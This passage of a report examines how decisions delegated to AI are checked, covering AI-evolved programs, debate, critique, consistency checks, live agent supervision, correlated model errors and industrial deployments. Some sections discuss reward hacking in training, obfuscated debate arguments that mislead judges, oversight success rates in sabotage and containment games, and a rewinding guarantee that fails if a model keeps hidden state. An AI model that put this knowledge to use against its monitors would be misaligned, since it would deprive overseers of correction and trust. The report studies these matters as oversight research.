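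She would also learn the truth if she made every decision alone and only recorded what the machine recommended. General distrust is a poor substitute, because if she gives the machine's errors enough extra weight, she will always recognise a worse machine but will also reject a better one.

This theoretical result applies to an idealised supervisor whose machine never changes. In practice, one way to obtain the missing outcomes is to follow everyone, as researchers did for two years in the MASAI trial so they could count the cancers that screening had failed to detect. A factory could similarly inspect a random sample of the machines that its maintenance software classifies as fine.

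Such inspections cost money, and even a supervisor who thinks about the long run may decide that they are not worth it. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves this for a simple case in which a decision-maker follows an optimal long-run strategy and faces an unlikely bad outcome. If she ever stops experimenting, she will go on overestimating the chance of that outcome. An organisation that wants to know how its system performs may need to require random checks, because a supervisor who does her best on each case may never make them.

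### What a record without failures proves

A system that has made no errors in 300 trials may still fail about 1 per cent of the time. If decisions fail independently, each with probability q, the probability of no failures in n decisions is (1 − q)ⁿ. For small q, this is about e^(−nq), which falls to 5 per cent when nq is about 3. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 3/n.

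After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. A firm that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still have up to 100 failures a day. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.01 per cent, or at most one failure a day for the same firm. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Proof logging showed that Gurobi had wrongly reported solutions as optimal on 4 of 1,786 problems. Ordinary testing can easily miss such errors. A test on 300 problems drawn at random from a similar collection would have had about an even chance of including none that triggered the error. If the test did include one, the testers would still have needed a way to recognise that the result was wrong.

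Comparing two low rates takes still more data. MASAI included more than 100,000 women, but only 82 interval cancers occurred with AI and 93 without. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is acceptable by that standard, but not that it reduces interval cancers.

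The 3/n rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the trials. Three hundred routes driven in dry weather provide little evidence about driving in snow. Google's mammography AI performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold for flagging a case.

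Software updates raise a similar problem. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its AI software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent, but there was almost no change for interval cancers. Although the update looks like an improvement, a hospital that installs it is using a somewhat different procedure from the one in the trial, because the risk score decided how many radiologists read each examination.

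### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can search for inputs that cause rare failures instead of waiting for the failures to occur by chance. This is especially useful when AI has written the program. In one common method, an AI agent repeatedly rewrites a program, an evaluator scores each version on a fixed set of test inputs, and the best versions go into the next round. The optimiser's curse applies here too, since part of the winning program's score may come from quirks of the test inputs.

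Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, tested 30 programs made in this way. They took the highest-scoring program from each combination of three systems for evolving programs, two AI models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five computing tasks, such as ordering database transactions.

Their tool, also called AICHILLES, compares each evolved program with the human-written original. It first works out which inputs are valid. Separate AI agents then search for inputs on which the evolved program crashes, runs more slowly, uses more memory or gives a worse solution. The tool confirms each weakness by running both programs, so the result does not depend on an agent's opinion. It found 49 distinct weaknesses:

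| Type of weakness | Number found | Evolved program compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 25 | Took much longer |
| Memory | 11 | Used much more memory |
| Correctness | 7 | Crashed or gave an invalid result where the original worked |
| Solution quality | 6 | Gave a valid but worse solution |

One of the tasks, Prism, is to spread AI models across a group of graphics processors without overloading any of them. The original program has 45 lines and goes through the models once, placing each on the processor with the lowest load. One evolved version has 456 lines and tries many orders and placement rules, then repeatedly tests whether moving or swapping models would help. It scored higher on the test inputs, but its running time grows much faster as processors are added. In a live system, demand could change before the program finished. On some inputs, its placements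 were also worse than the original's.

Another program decides how many copies of each part of a large AI model to run. The original adds one copy at a time, always for the most overloaded part. An evolved version saves time by adding 20 copies at once from a ranked list. With 8 parts and 288 copies, the list had only 8 entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read a ninth.

Zhou and colleagues also ran random testing and three other methods for six hours to look for weaknesses. These methods found some crashes but none of the cases in which the evolved program gave a worse solution than the original. Such cases often depend on an unusual combination of inputs, and the output doesn't look wrong unless someone compares it with the original's.

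The researchers next tried to prevent the weaknesses, using one of the three systems with Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions warning the model about them were not enough. The researchers then ran AICHILLES on every new version and applied a 100-point penalty if it found any weakness. AICHILLES found none in the final programs, but on some tasks much of the improvement over the human-written programs disappeared.

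| Task | Gain without the penalty | Gain with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | 49% | 3.9% |
| Placing AI models on processors (Prism) | 19% | 0% |
| Copying parts of an AI model to balance load | 12% | 21% |
| Reordering data for a language model | 5% | 3% |
| Sending data between cloud providers | −0.1% | −0.1% |

On the first two tasks, most of the original gain seems to have come from methods that do badly on other inputs. The load-balancing program improved when the penalty applied, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

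The penalty was also strict because it treated any weakness as disqualifying, however rarely the input might occur. A deliberate search for failures cannot show how often they would happen in normal use. A company might reasonably accept a program that is occasionally slow in return for a 49 per cent gain, if it knew about the problem and could switch back to the original. However, the tool that found no weaknesses in the programs had also guided their development, so a different search might still find some.

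## Can other AI systems do the checking?

AICHILLES could confirm a weakness by running two programs and comparing the results. No such test exists for a price list or a five-year depot plan, and if an expert's own answer differs from the AI's, hers may be the wrong one. Scalable oversight instead gives the expert help from other AI systems. It rests on the hope that judging a well-chosen objection takes less skill than solving the problem. For example, if another system objects that a bridge on the proposed route is closed, a dispatcher can confirm this even if she could never find the best route herself.

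### Critique

In critique, a second model looks for flaws in the first one's answer. This would suit the hospital schedule that overlooked the single robotic scope. Searching 36 operations for every possible clash is slow, but if a critic reports that operations 12 and 29 both need the scope at ten o'clock, a nurse can confirm it by reading two lines, without having to trust the critic. The danger is that the critic misses a clash and the schedule looks sound.

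*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge if a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems are right. In one version, only the answering model argued its case. In the other, a critic also examined the answer and could agree or disagree. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

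In those two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also worked through problems themselves less often when they had a critic. In one pairing, the judge had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation can test both conditions before it relies on a critic. It can also save money by stopping after one critique, since that gave almost all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing.

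### Debate

In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Suppose a delivery firm asks whether it can close its northern depot and still reach every customer by noon. One model argues that it can. The other objects that vans from the southern depot cannot reach 40 villages across the river in time. The first replies that the vans can use the bridge at the mill. The second says that the bridge is closed to vans of that weight. The manager, acting as judge, can settle the matter by looking up the bridge's weight limit, without reviewing thousands of routes.

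Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and analysed it mathematically. The delivery round example shows why debate is powerful in theory. The claim that no shorter route exists may have no short proof, but the opponent in a debate can refute it by producing a shorter route. If the opponent is able to find one and is trying to win, but produces none, the judge can accept the claim.

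More rounds of argument extend this to harder problems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) restates the main result, that debate lets a judge with little computing time decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the problem), even if solving them would take far longer than anyone could wait. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript.

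The result holds in an idealised setting where the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge answers the small final questions correctly, and one debater argues for the truth.

Guan and colleagues remove the need for a truthful debater in some cases. A supervisor who controls the computer can save a model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The method applies to calculations that combine many separate judgements and whose result would still hold if a small share of them were wrong. If the result is wrong, more than that share of the reported judgements must be wrong, so checking a random sample will probably find one. In a test with up to 67 million judgements by an image classifier, the checker typically had to repeat about 76. The guarantee fails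 if the model can store information somewhere that the supervisor does not reset.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose one model argues that 90 buses are enough for a school district and supports this with 100 smaller claims about traffic, loading times and delays. One of the claims is false, but neither that model nor its honest opponent can find it. The opponent correctly argues that 90 buses are too few, but loses because it cannot point to an error. The judge cannot accept the objection that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

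Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments. Their version of debate changes the opponent's job:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
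4. The debate moves to that claim and continues in the same way until a person can judge what is left.

In the bus example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99 per cent, which is fair when one claim is false and nobody can tell which. These estimates are still low enough to defeat the argument, which needs all 100 claims to be true. If the claims were independent, the chance of that would be only 37 per cent. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it cannot locate the false claim either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing.

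The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. If all 100 claims were true, each estimate of 99 per cent would be nearly right, and the prover would gain little by attacking any of them. The prover therefore needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion holds despite small changes in the probabilities. For example, it might offer trial runs on so many bus routes that no single run is decisive. The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

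### What happens in real debates

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain that year when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. The share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but more than two in five were still wrong. Reading a single model's argument for one statement, true or false, did not help. Combining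 several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

Debate had a less predictable effect on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Weak judges may find adversarial arguments hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3 points better when the two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did about 3 points worse.

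Debate can still filter out many errors. In *VeRA* (2026), a single GPT-5.2 judge wrongly accepted about 25 of 195 candidate answers per run, while a debate system wrongly accepted 3. The debate system called a model up to 25 times for each answer, so the extra computing may explain part of the improvement.

All these tests use a judge to assess finished answers. Developers also use judges to train models, and a model in training gradually learns to give answers the judge scores highly, whether or not they are correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed high for much longer. However, critics in early trials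 won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

### Consistency checks

A supervisor can also ask a system several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. The dispatcher might ask for the shortest round with the pharmacy's noon deadline, then for the shortest round without it. Removing a constraint can never make the shortest round longer, so if the second answer is longer than the first, the software has made a mistake. She can detect this without knowing the shortest round in either case.

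*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. The program rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling cannot affect who wins, but it changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random testing.

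An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but often doesn't show which one. Consistent answers prove much less, because the dispatcher's check will still pass if the software's trips with and without the deadline are both ten minutes too long.

### As the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well oversight works as the supervised system becomes more capable than its overseer. Models of different strength played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. The study rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

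With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the overseer and the stronger system it was checking, oversight had an estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent in debate. The rate was 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, where players must identify a hidden killer, 10.0 per cent in finding sabotage in a program, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt to contain an AI. These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, and they fall further with stronger systems. Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while debaters barely got better at misleading them. The estimates extrapolate from games between older models, so the order of the four is more informative than the exact percentages.

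Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect in training, where the model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner. An extra round of debate made up for this, so a wider gap in ability between model and judge may call for more elaborate oversight.

### Supervising an agent while it works

An AI agent can send a refund or cancel an order before anyone has assessed its plan. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether another model can intervene in time. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model saw the work so far and could replace the action with a different one, but only once per run. It was not told whether the run would end well.

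The shop was a simulation, so the researchers could restore it to the moment of the intervention. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rates measures the intervention's effect, excluding any recovery the agent would have made anyway. The net score also deducts 5 points for each interruption.

The supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

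| Supervisor | Net damage prevented (points) | Gain on failing runs (points) | False alarms on 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 |

The best supervisors rescued a little under half of the failing runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, which suggests that constant supervision need not be expensive. GPT-6.1 Sol came last here, although it was among the better models at repairing the same failures afterwards, with the whole run available and the failure already known. Its gain on that task was 45.2 points. A firm should therefore not choose a live supervisor by how well it repairs past failures.

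The false alarms did almost no harm in this shop, but 71 per cent of the runs failed. If only 1 run in 100 failed, a supervisor with DeepSeek's rates would raise about 12 false alarms for each real failure. At 5 points each, the interruptions would lose more points than the supervisor saved. The study also covers only one simulated business and only honest mistakes by small models, most of them made by a single model.

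### Do the models make the same mistakes?

A second model is an independent check only if it fails in different places from the first. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

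If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 1 per cent of false claims will get past both. This rises to 3.7 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Real AI models clearly tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking a wrong option at random would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend and showed that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. The problem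 looks worse in forecasting, on which many plans depend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

Adding more AI judges helps little because their errors are correlated. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of r is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel judged 72.0 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven.

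Consistency checks can expose some of these shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so the check misses the error. On three sets of questions, 8 to 37 per cent of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, but contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 per cent of it false.

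Defenders of AI oversight reply that organisations can choose more varied checkers, and some evidence supports this. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each of its members, and errors correlated less across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in seven-judge panels drawn from five AI models, but did not help panels made up of copies of one model.

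Using a checker from a different manufacturer gives only weak protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, a smaller reduction than a more accurate checker would have achieved, and a second way of reading the verdicts showed no reduction.

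Giving the checking model information that the first system did not use is probably the better remedy. The debates that helped judges in 2024 gave them evidence they had not seen. Two models that read the same faulty table of travel times can agree on the same bad route, even if different developers built them. A delivery firm could therefore give its checking model yesterday's vehicle tracking data and the drivers' complaints, which the routing software did not use.

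### Where a person must still judge

Debate reduces a large question to a small one, but someone still has to answer the small one correctly. The manager must get the bridge's real weight limit from a source that neither debater controls. In the theory, human judgement is the standard of truth, so a judge's systematic errors carry over into the verdict.

People also need to examine some of the cases on which the models agree. If a firm refers only disagreements to its staff, nobody will see the errors the models share. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts would show how common those errors are.

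Most of the experiments used questions with known answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, because researchers could not otherwise have scored the judges. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to less clear-cut tasks, which include many planning decisions. Two models can establish that closing the northern depot would save money and make 40 villages wait until the afternoon for their parcels, but the firm's managers have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

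## What has delegation gained in industry, and how was the gain checked?

The electricity a cooling plant uses can be read off a meter, whereas the result of a five-year depot plan can't be measured so easily. Calculating the saving also requires an estimate of how much electricity the plant would have used under the old controls. Some of the gains that companies report from delegating such decisions are based on much better comparisons than others.

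### Cooling Google's data centres

The servers in a data centre give off heat and need constant cooling. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. By 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly under their supervision, as Gamble and Gao report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

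The operators' feedback led to the change. They had learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and the operators wanted the same savings without the manual work.

Every five minutes, the system goes through these steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data, predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
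3. The system drops actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, along with any that would break the operators' safety constraints.
4. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

There are billions of possible actions, so no operator could confirm within five minutes that the system chose the best one. Instead, the operators set the operating limits, and two separate programs enforce them. If the system still breaks a limit, the equipment automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to the older rule-based controls at any time. Google restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

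When direct control began, the plants used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically. Nine months later, they used about 30 per cent less than the historical level. These percentages apply to the energy used for cooling, not to the data centres' total electricity use.

Google measured this gain itself, with a before-and-after comparison. Dividing energy use by the amount of cooling adjusts for busier servers but not for the weather, which matters because one way the system learned to save energy was by making the water colder than usual in winter. Gamble and Gao mention no data centres that stayed on the old controls for comparison. They attribute the improvement over the nine months to the growing amount of training data, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate this from other causes.

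### The trials with Trane

DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, on a later, fairer comparison. They tested a similar system at a university plant that cooled several buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn a high score over time, and here a high score meant low energy use.

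The system chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Engineers instead used their own rule to decide how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) to run, because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the software looked only 15 minutes ahead.

For each decision, the software compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings, far more than a person could review. It had to respect 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which it could guarantee, and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the software treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. It kept an action only if

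μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and u is the limit.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7 °C. An action with an average prediction of 6.6 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 passes, because the two add up to 6.8. An action with an average of 6.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7 fails, because the total is 7.2, even though its average is lower. The software usually picked the passing action with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the standard deviation. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried a promising but less certain action to learn from it. If no action passed, the old controller took over, and Trane had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume.

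To measure the savings, the researchers let the new system and Trane's rule-based controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They excluded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller might still be affecting the building. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling demand and compared the controllers only within each group, so that milder weather or lower demand would not be counted as savings.

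The new system saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. It kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did, though neither always did so. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the savings at an average plant would probably be larger. But the system saved most in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment had spare capacity. Because the trial covered only three months between seasons, it cannot show how much the system would save over a full year.

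Luo and colleagues all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so here too the developers measured their own system. But they describe in unusual detail why it was hard to evaluate.

A model could predict energy use accurately and still be useless for choosing settings. The old controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so early networks predicted energy use well from the weather and demand, but their predictions hardly changed when the researchers changed the settings. The researchers wrote tests based on a few dozen relationships that cooling experts already knew. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when demand is low but saves energy when demand is high. The main criterion for putting a new model into use became how well it reproduced these relationships. This let the experts check that the model agreed with what they knew, even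 though they could not review each decision.

The plant and the software also changed during the trial, as sensors drifted out of calibration and engineers fixed bugs. The savings grew over time, but the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from extra data, software fixes or autumn weather. They did not have time to test which parts of their design had helped.

The constraints also took a lot of work. A building manager can easily say whether a particular situation is acceptable, but these managers had never needed to write down every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, leaving the software with no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the researchers discovered when they saw the old controller taking actions that the new one was not allowed to take. In both cases, the researchers worked with Trane to correct the constraints.

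### Letting AI write the rule

A company can also have an AI system write a program and then let that program make the decisions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), writes such programs by repeatedly rewriting and scoring them, as do the systems whose programs AICHILLES tested. *AlphaEvolve*, the accompanying technical paper, adds that scoring programs on several measures often improves the result even when only one measure matters, perhaps because it preserves a wider variety of ideas.

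Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Poor assignments waste capacity, for example by leaving a machine with idle processors but no free memory for another job. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. By May 2025 Google had used the rule for more than a year.

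Nobody can confirm from the rule's text that it is the best possible, or work out by hand what it will do across all of Google's machines. Google therefore tested it in a simulator built from past workloads before using it live, according to VentureBeat. The 0.7 per cent is Google's own figure.

Google DeepMind also says that engineers can interpret and debug a rule in readable code, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. Readable code can still contain hidden weaknesses, as AICHILLES found in other AI-evolved programs. But an engineer who notices a bad assignment can trace it to a line of the rule, which is not possible with a neural network.

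Other uses of AlphaEvolve allowed stricter checks. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked. It also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, a gain that Google could truthfully report as either 23 per cent or 1 per cent. One component of the training software became 23 per cent faster, but this shortened the whole training process by only 1 per cent, which implies that the component had taken up about a twentieth of the time.

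Grid operators must decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at low cost without overloading any lines. Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions, but only 14 per cent of them were feasible. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve system helped to raise this share to more than 88 per cent. Google says this reduces the need for costly further processing of the network's answers, but does not say that any live grid uses the network. The figure also does not show how close the feasible solutions are to the cheapest ones.

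The same announcement reports that FM Logistic, a customer, improved its routing efficiency by 10.4 per cent over solutions it had already optimised heavily, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. The saving may be real, but if the percentage refers to distance, it applies to routes totalling only about 400 kilometres a day.

Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, which provide a starting program and a scoring function. The scoring function can leave something out, as the shortest-time model left out Amazon's parcel bags.

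### A disputed gain in chip design

Outsiders have tried to confirm Google's measurements of how well its AI method lays out computer chips. A chip contains large blocks, such as memory, and their positions affect its speed, power use and size. Engineers cannot compare every possible layout. In June 2021 a Google team reported in the journal *Nature* that its reinforcement learning method, later named AlphaChip, could produce in under six hours layouts that matched or beat those of human designers.

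The software places the blocks one at a time. It then receives a score that stands in for the quality of the finished chip:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Lower is better. The real speed and power use become known only after other design software has positioned the remaining parts and connected everything.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" and says Google used them in three generations of its AI chips. But Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argued that the method lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely to accept harmful ones as it runs. Markov relied on two evaluations, one from inside Google and one by a team at the University of California, San Diego.

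The method's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that the San Diego team had:

- skipped pre-training, in which the software practises on other chips first
- used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and half as many graphics processors
- stopped training too early
- tested the method on older chip technology than Google's.

Goldie and colleagues also report that *Nature* investigated the criticisms and upheld the paper, adding an addendum in 2024. Google's chip designers used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of chips, then 15 and 25 in the next two. They were slow to trust the layouts, even after the layouts were scoring better than human ones. In a blind test inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 of 20 chip blocks and another on 15 of 20, but licence terms prevent Google from publishing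 the comparison. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own invention, and they point out that Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools.

The San Diego team repeated its work to address most of these objections. The new version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) passed peer review in December 2025. The researchers started from the pre-trained model Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended length of training and added test chips that use modern technology. They used 256 collecting programs and cited Google's own publications to argue that more would only speed up training.

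They reproduced part of Google's reported results. On the one modern test chip that Google has made public, their run of AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, which suggests that they were using the method properly. But simulated annealing reached 0.750 in a fifth of the time, on much less hardware. Across nine other tests, simulated annealing had the lowest cost in six and AlphaChip in three. However, the pre-trained AlphaChip did better than simulated annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine.

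They could not reproduce the large speed-up from pre-training that Google had reported. Results also varied between runs with identical settings, and training sometimes failed altogether.

Perhaps the most important finding is that the score is a poor guide to the finished chip. For a four-core processor called BlackParrot, designed in modern chip technology, AlphaChip's layout scored 0.91 and human experts' layout scored 1.19, where lower is better. Yet the finished version of the experts' layout needed 27 per cent less wire and came much closer to meeting its timing targets. In a separate test of 30 layouts of one chip, there was almost no correlation between their rankings by score and by timing. All 30 already had fairly low scores, so the score may still be useful for weeding out bad layouts. Goldie and colleagues had called an earlier version of this correlation study flawed.

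Outsiders still cannot test Google's main claim, which concerns its own chips. Cheng and colleagues report that neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025, and that they knew of no published study in which others had reproduced the claims. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmark results and did not get them. AlphaChip may work well on Google's designs and less well on the public ones. Google's repeated use of the layouts is evidence that its engineers find them good enough to manufacture, but it does not show that a cheaper method would have done worse.

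Researchers are still trying to match human experts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that layout quality depends on many factors besides wire length, including power delivery and electrical characteristics. It proposes learning the objective from experts' layouts, which might capture considerations that nobody has written into a formula.

### Has this kind of control spread?

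There is little public evidence that reinforcement learning is widely used to cool buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists only the two Trane sites and classes them as field experiments, not a broad rollout. It leaves out Google's data centres because no public source confirms that reinforcement learning controls them, though Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's. The survey would also miss companies that use such systems without publishing results.

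The clearest recent example of large-scale use is the stock control system at Alibaba, a Chinese company. As of October 2025, it decides how much to reorder for every product on Alibaba's Tmall shopping site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. No one could review so many orders, but the rule is simple. A neural network sets a target level of stock, and the system orders the difference between the target and what is in the warehouse or on its way. If the target is 120 units, with 50 in stock and 30 on the way, it orders 40. A manager can judge whether 120 is a sensible target without knowing how the network calculated it.

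Alibaba's results also show how a gain can shrink when a company moves from a favourable test to wider use. Two other systems in Rawat's survey follow the same pattern:

| System | Result in a narrower test | Result in wider or live use |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba stock control | 9.5 fewer days of stock, for selected international products | 1 to 2 fewer days, for all products |
| Alibaba advertising bids | 35% more sales per unit of spending, for 10 advertisers with separate keywords | 6% more, for 1,000 competing advertisers |
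| YouTube video compression | 6.3% less data at the same quality, on test clips | 4% less, on part of YouTube's live traffic |

Alibaba had hand-picked the products for its stock-control pilot, and it compared the full rollout with a simulation of the old system, not with the old system running live. In advertising, each bidder's gain came partly at the expense of others, so much of it disappeared once a thousand bidders used the same software. When Alibaba changed the software to reward each bidder for the results of the whole group as well as its own, the gain rose to 13 per cent.

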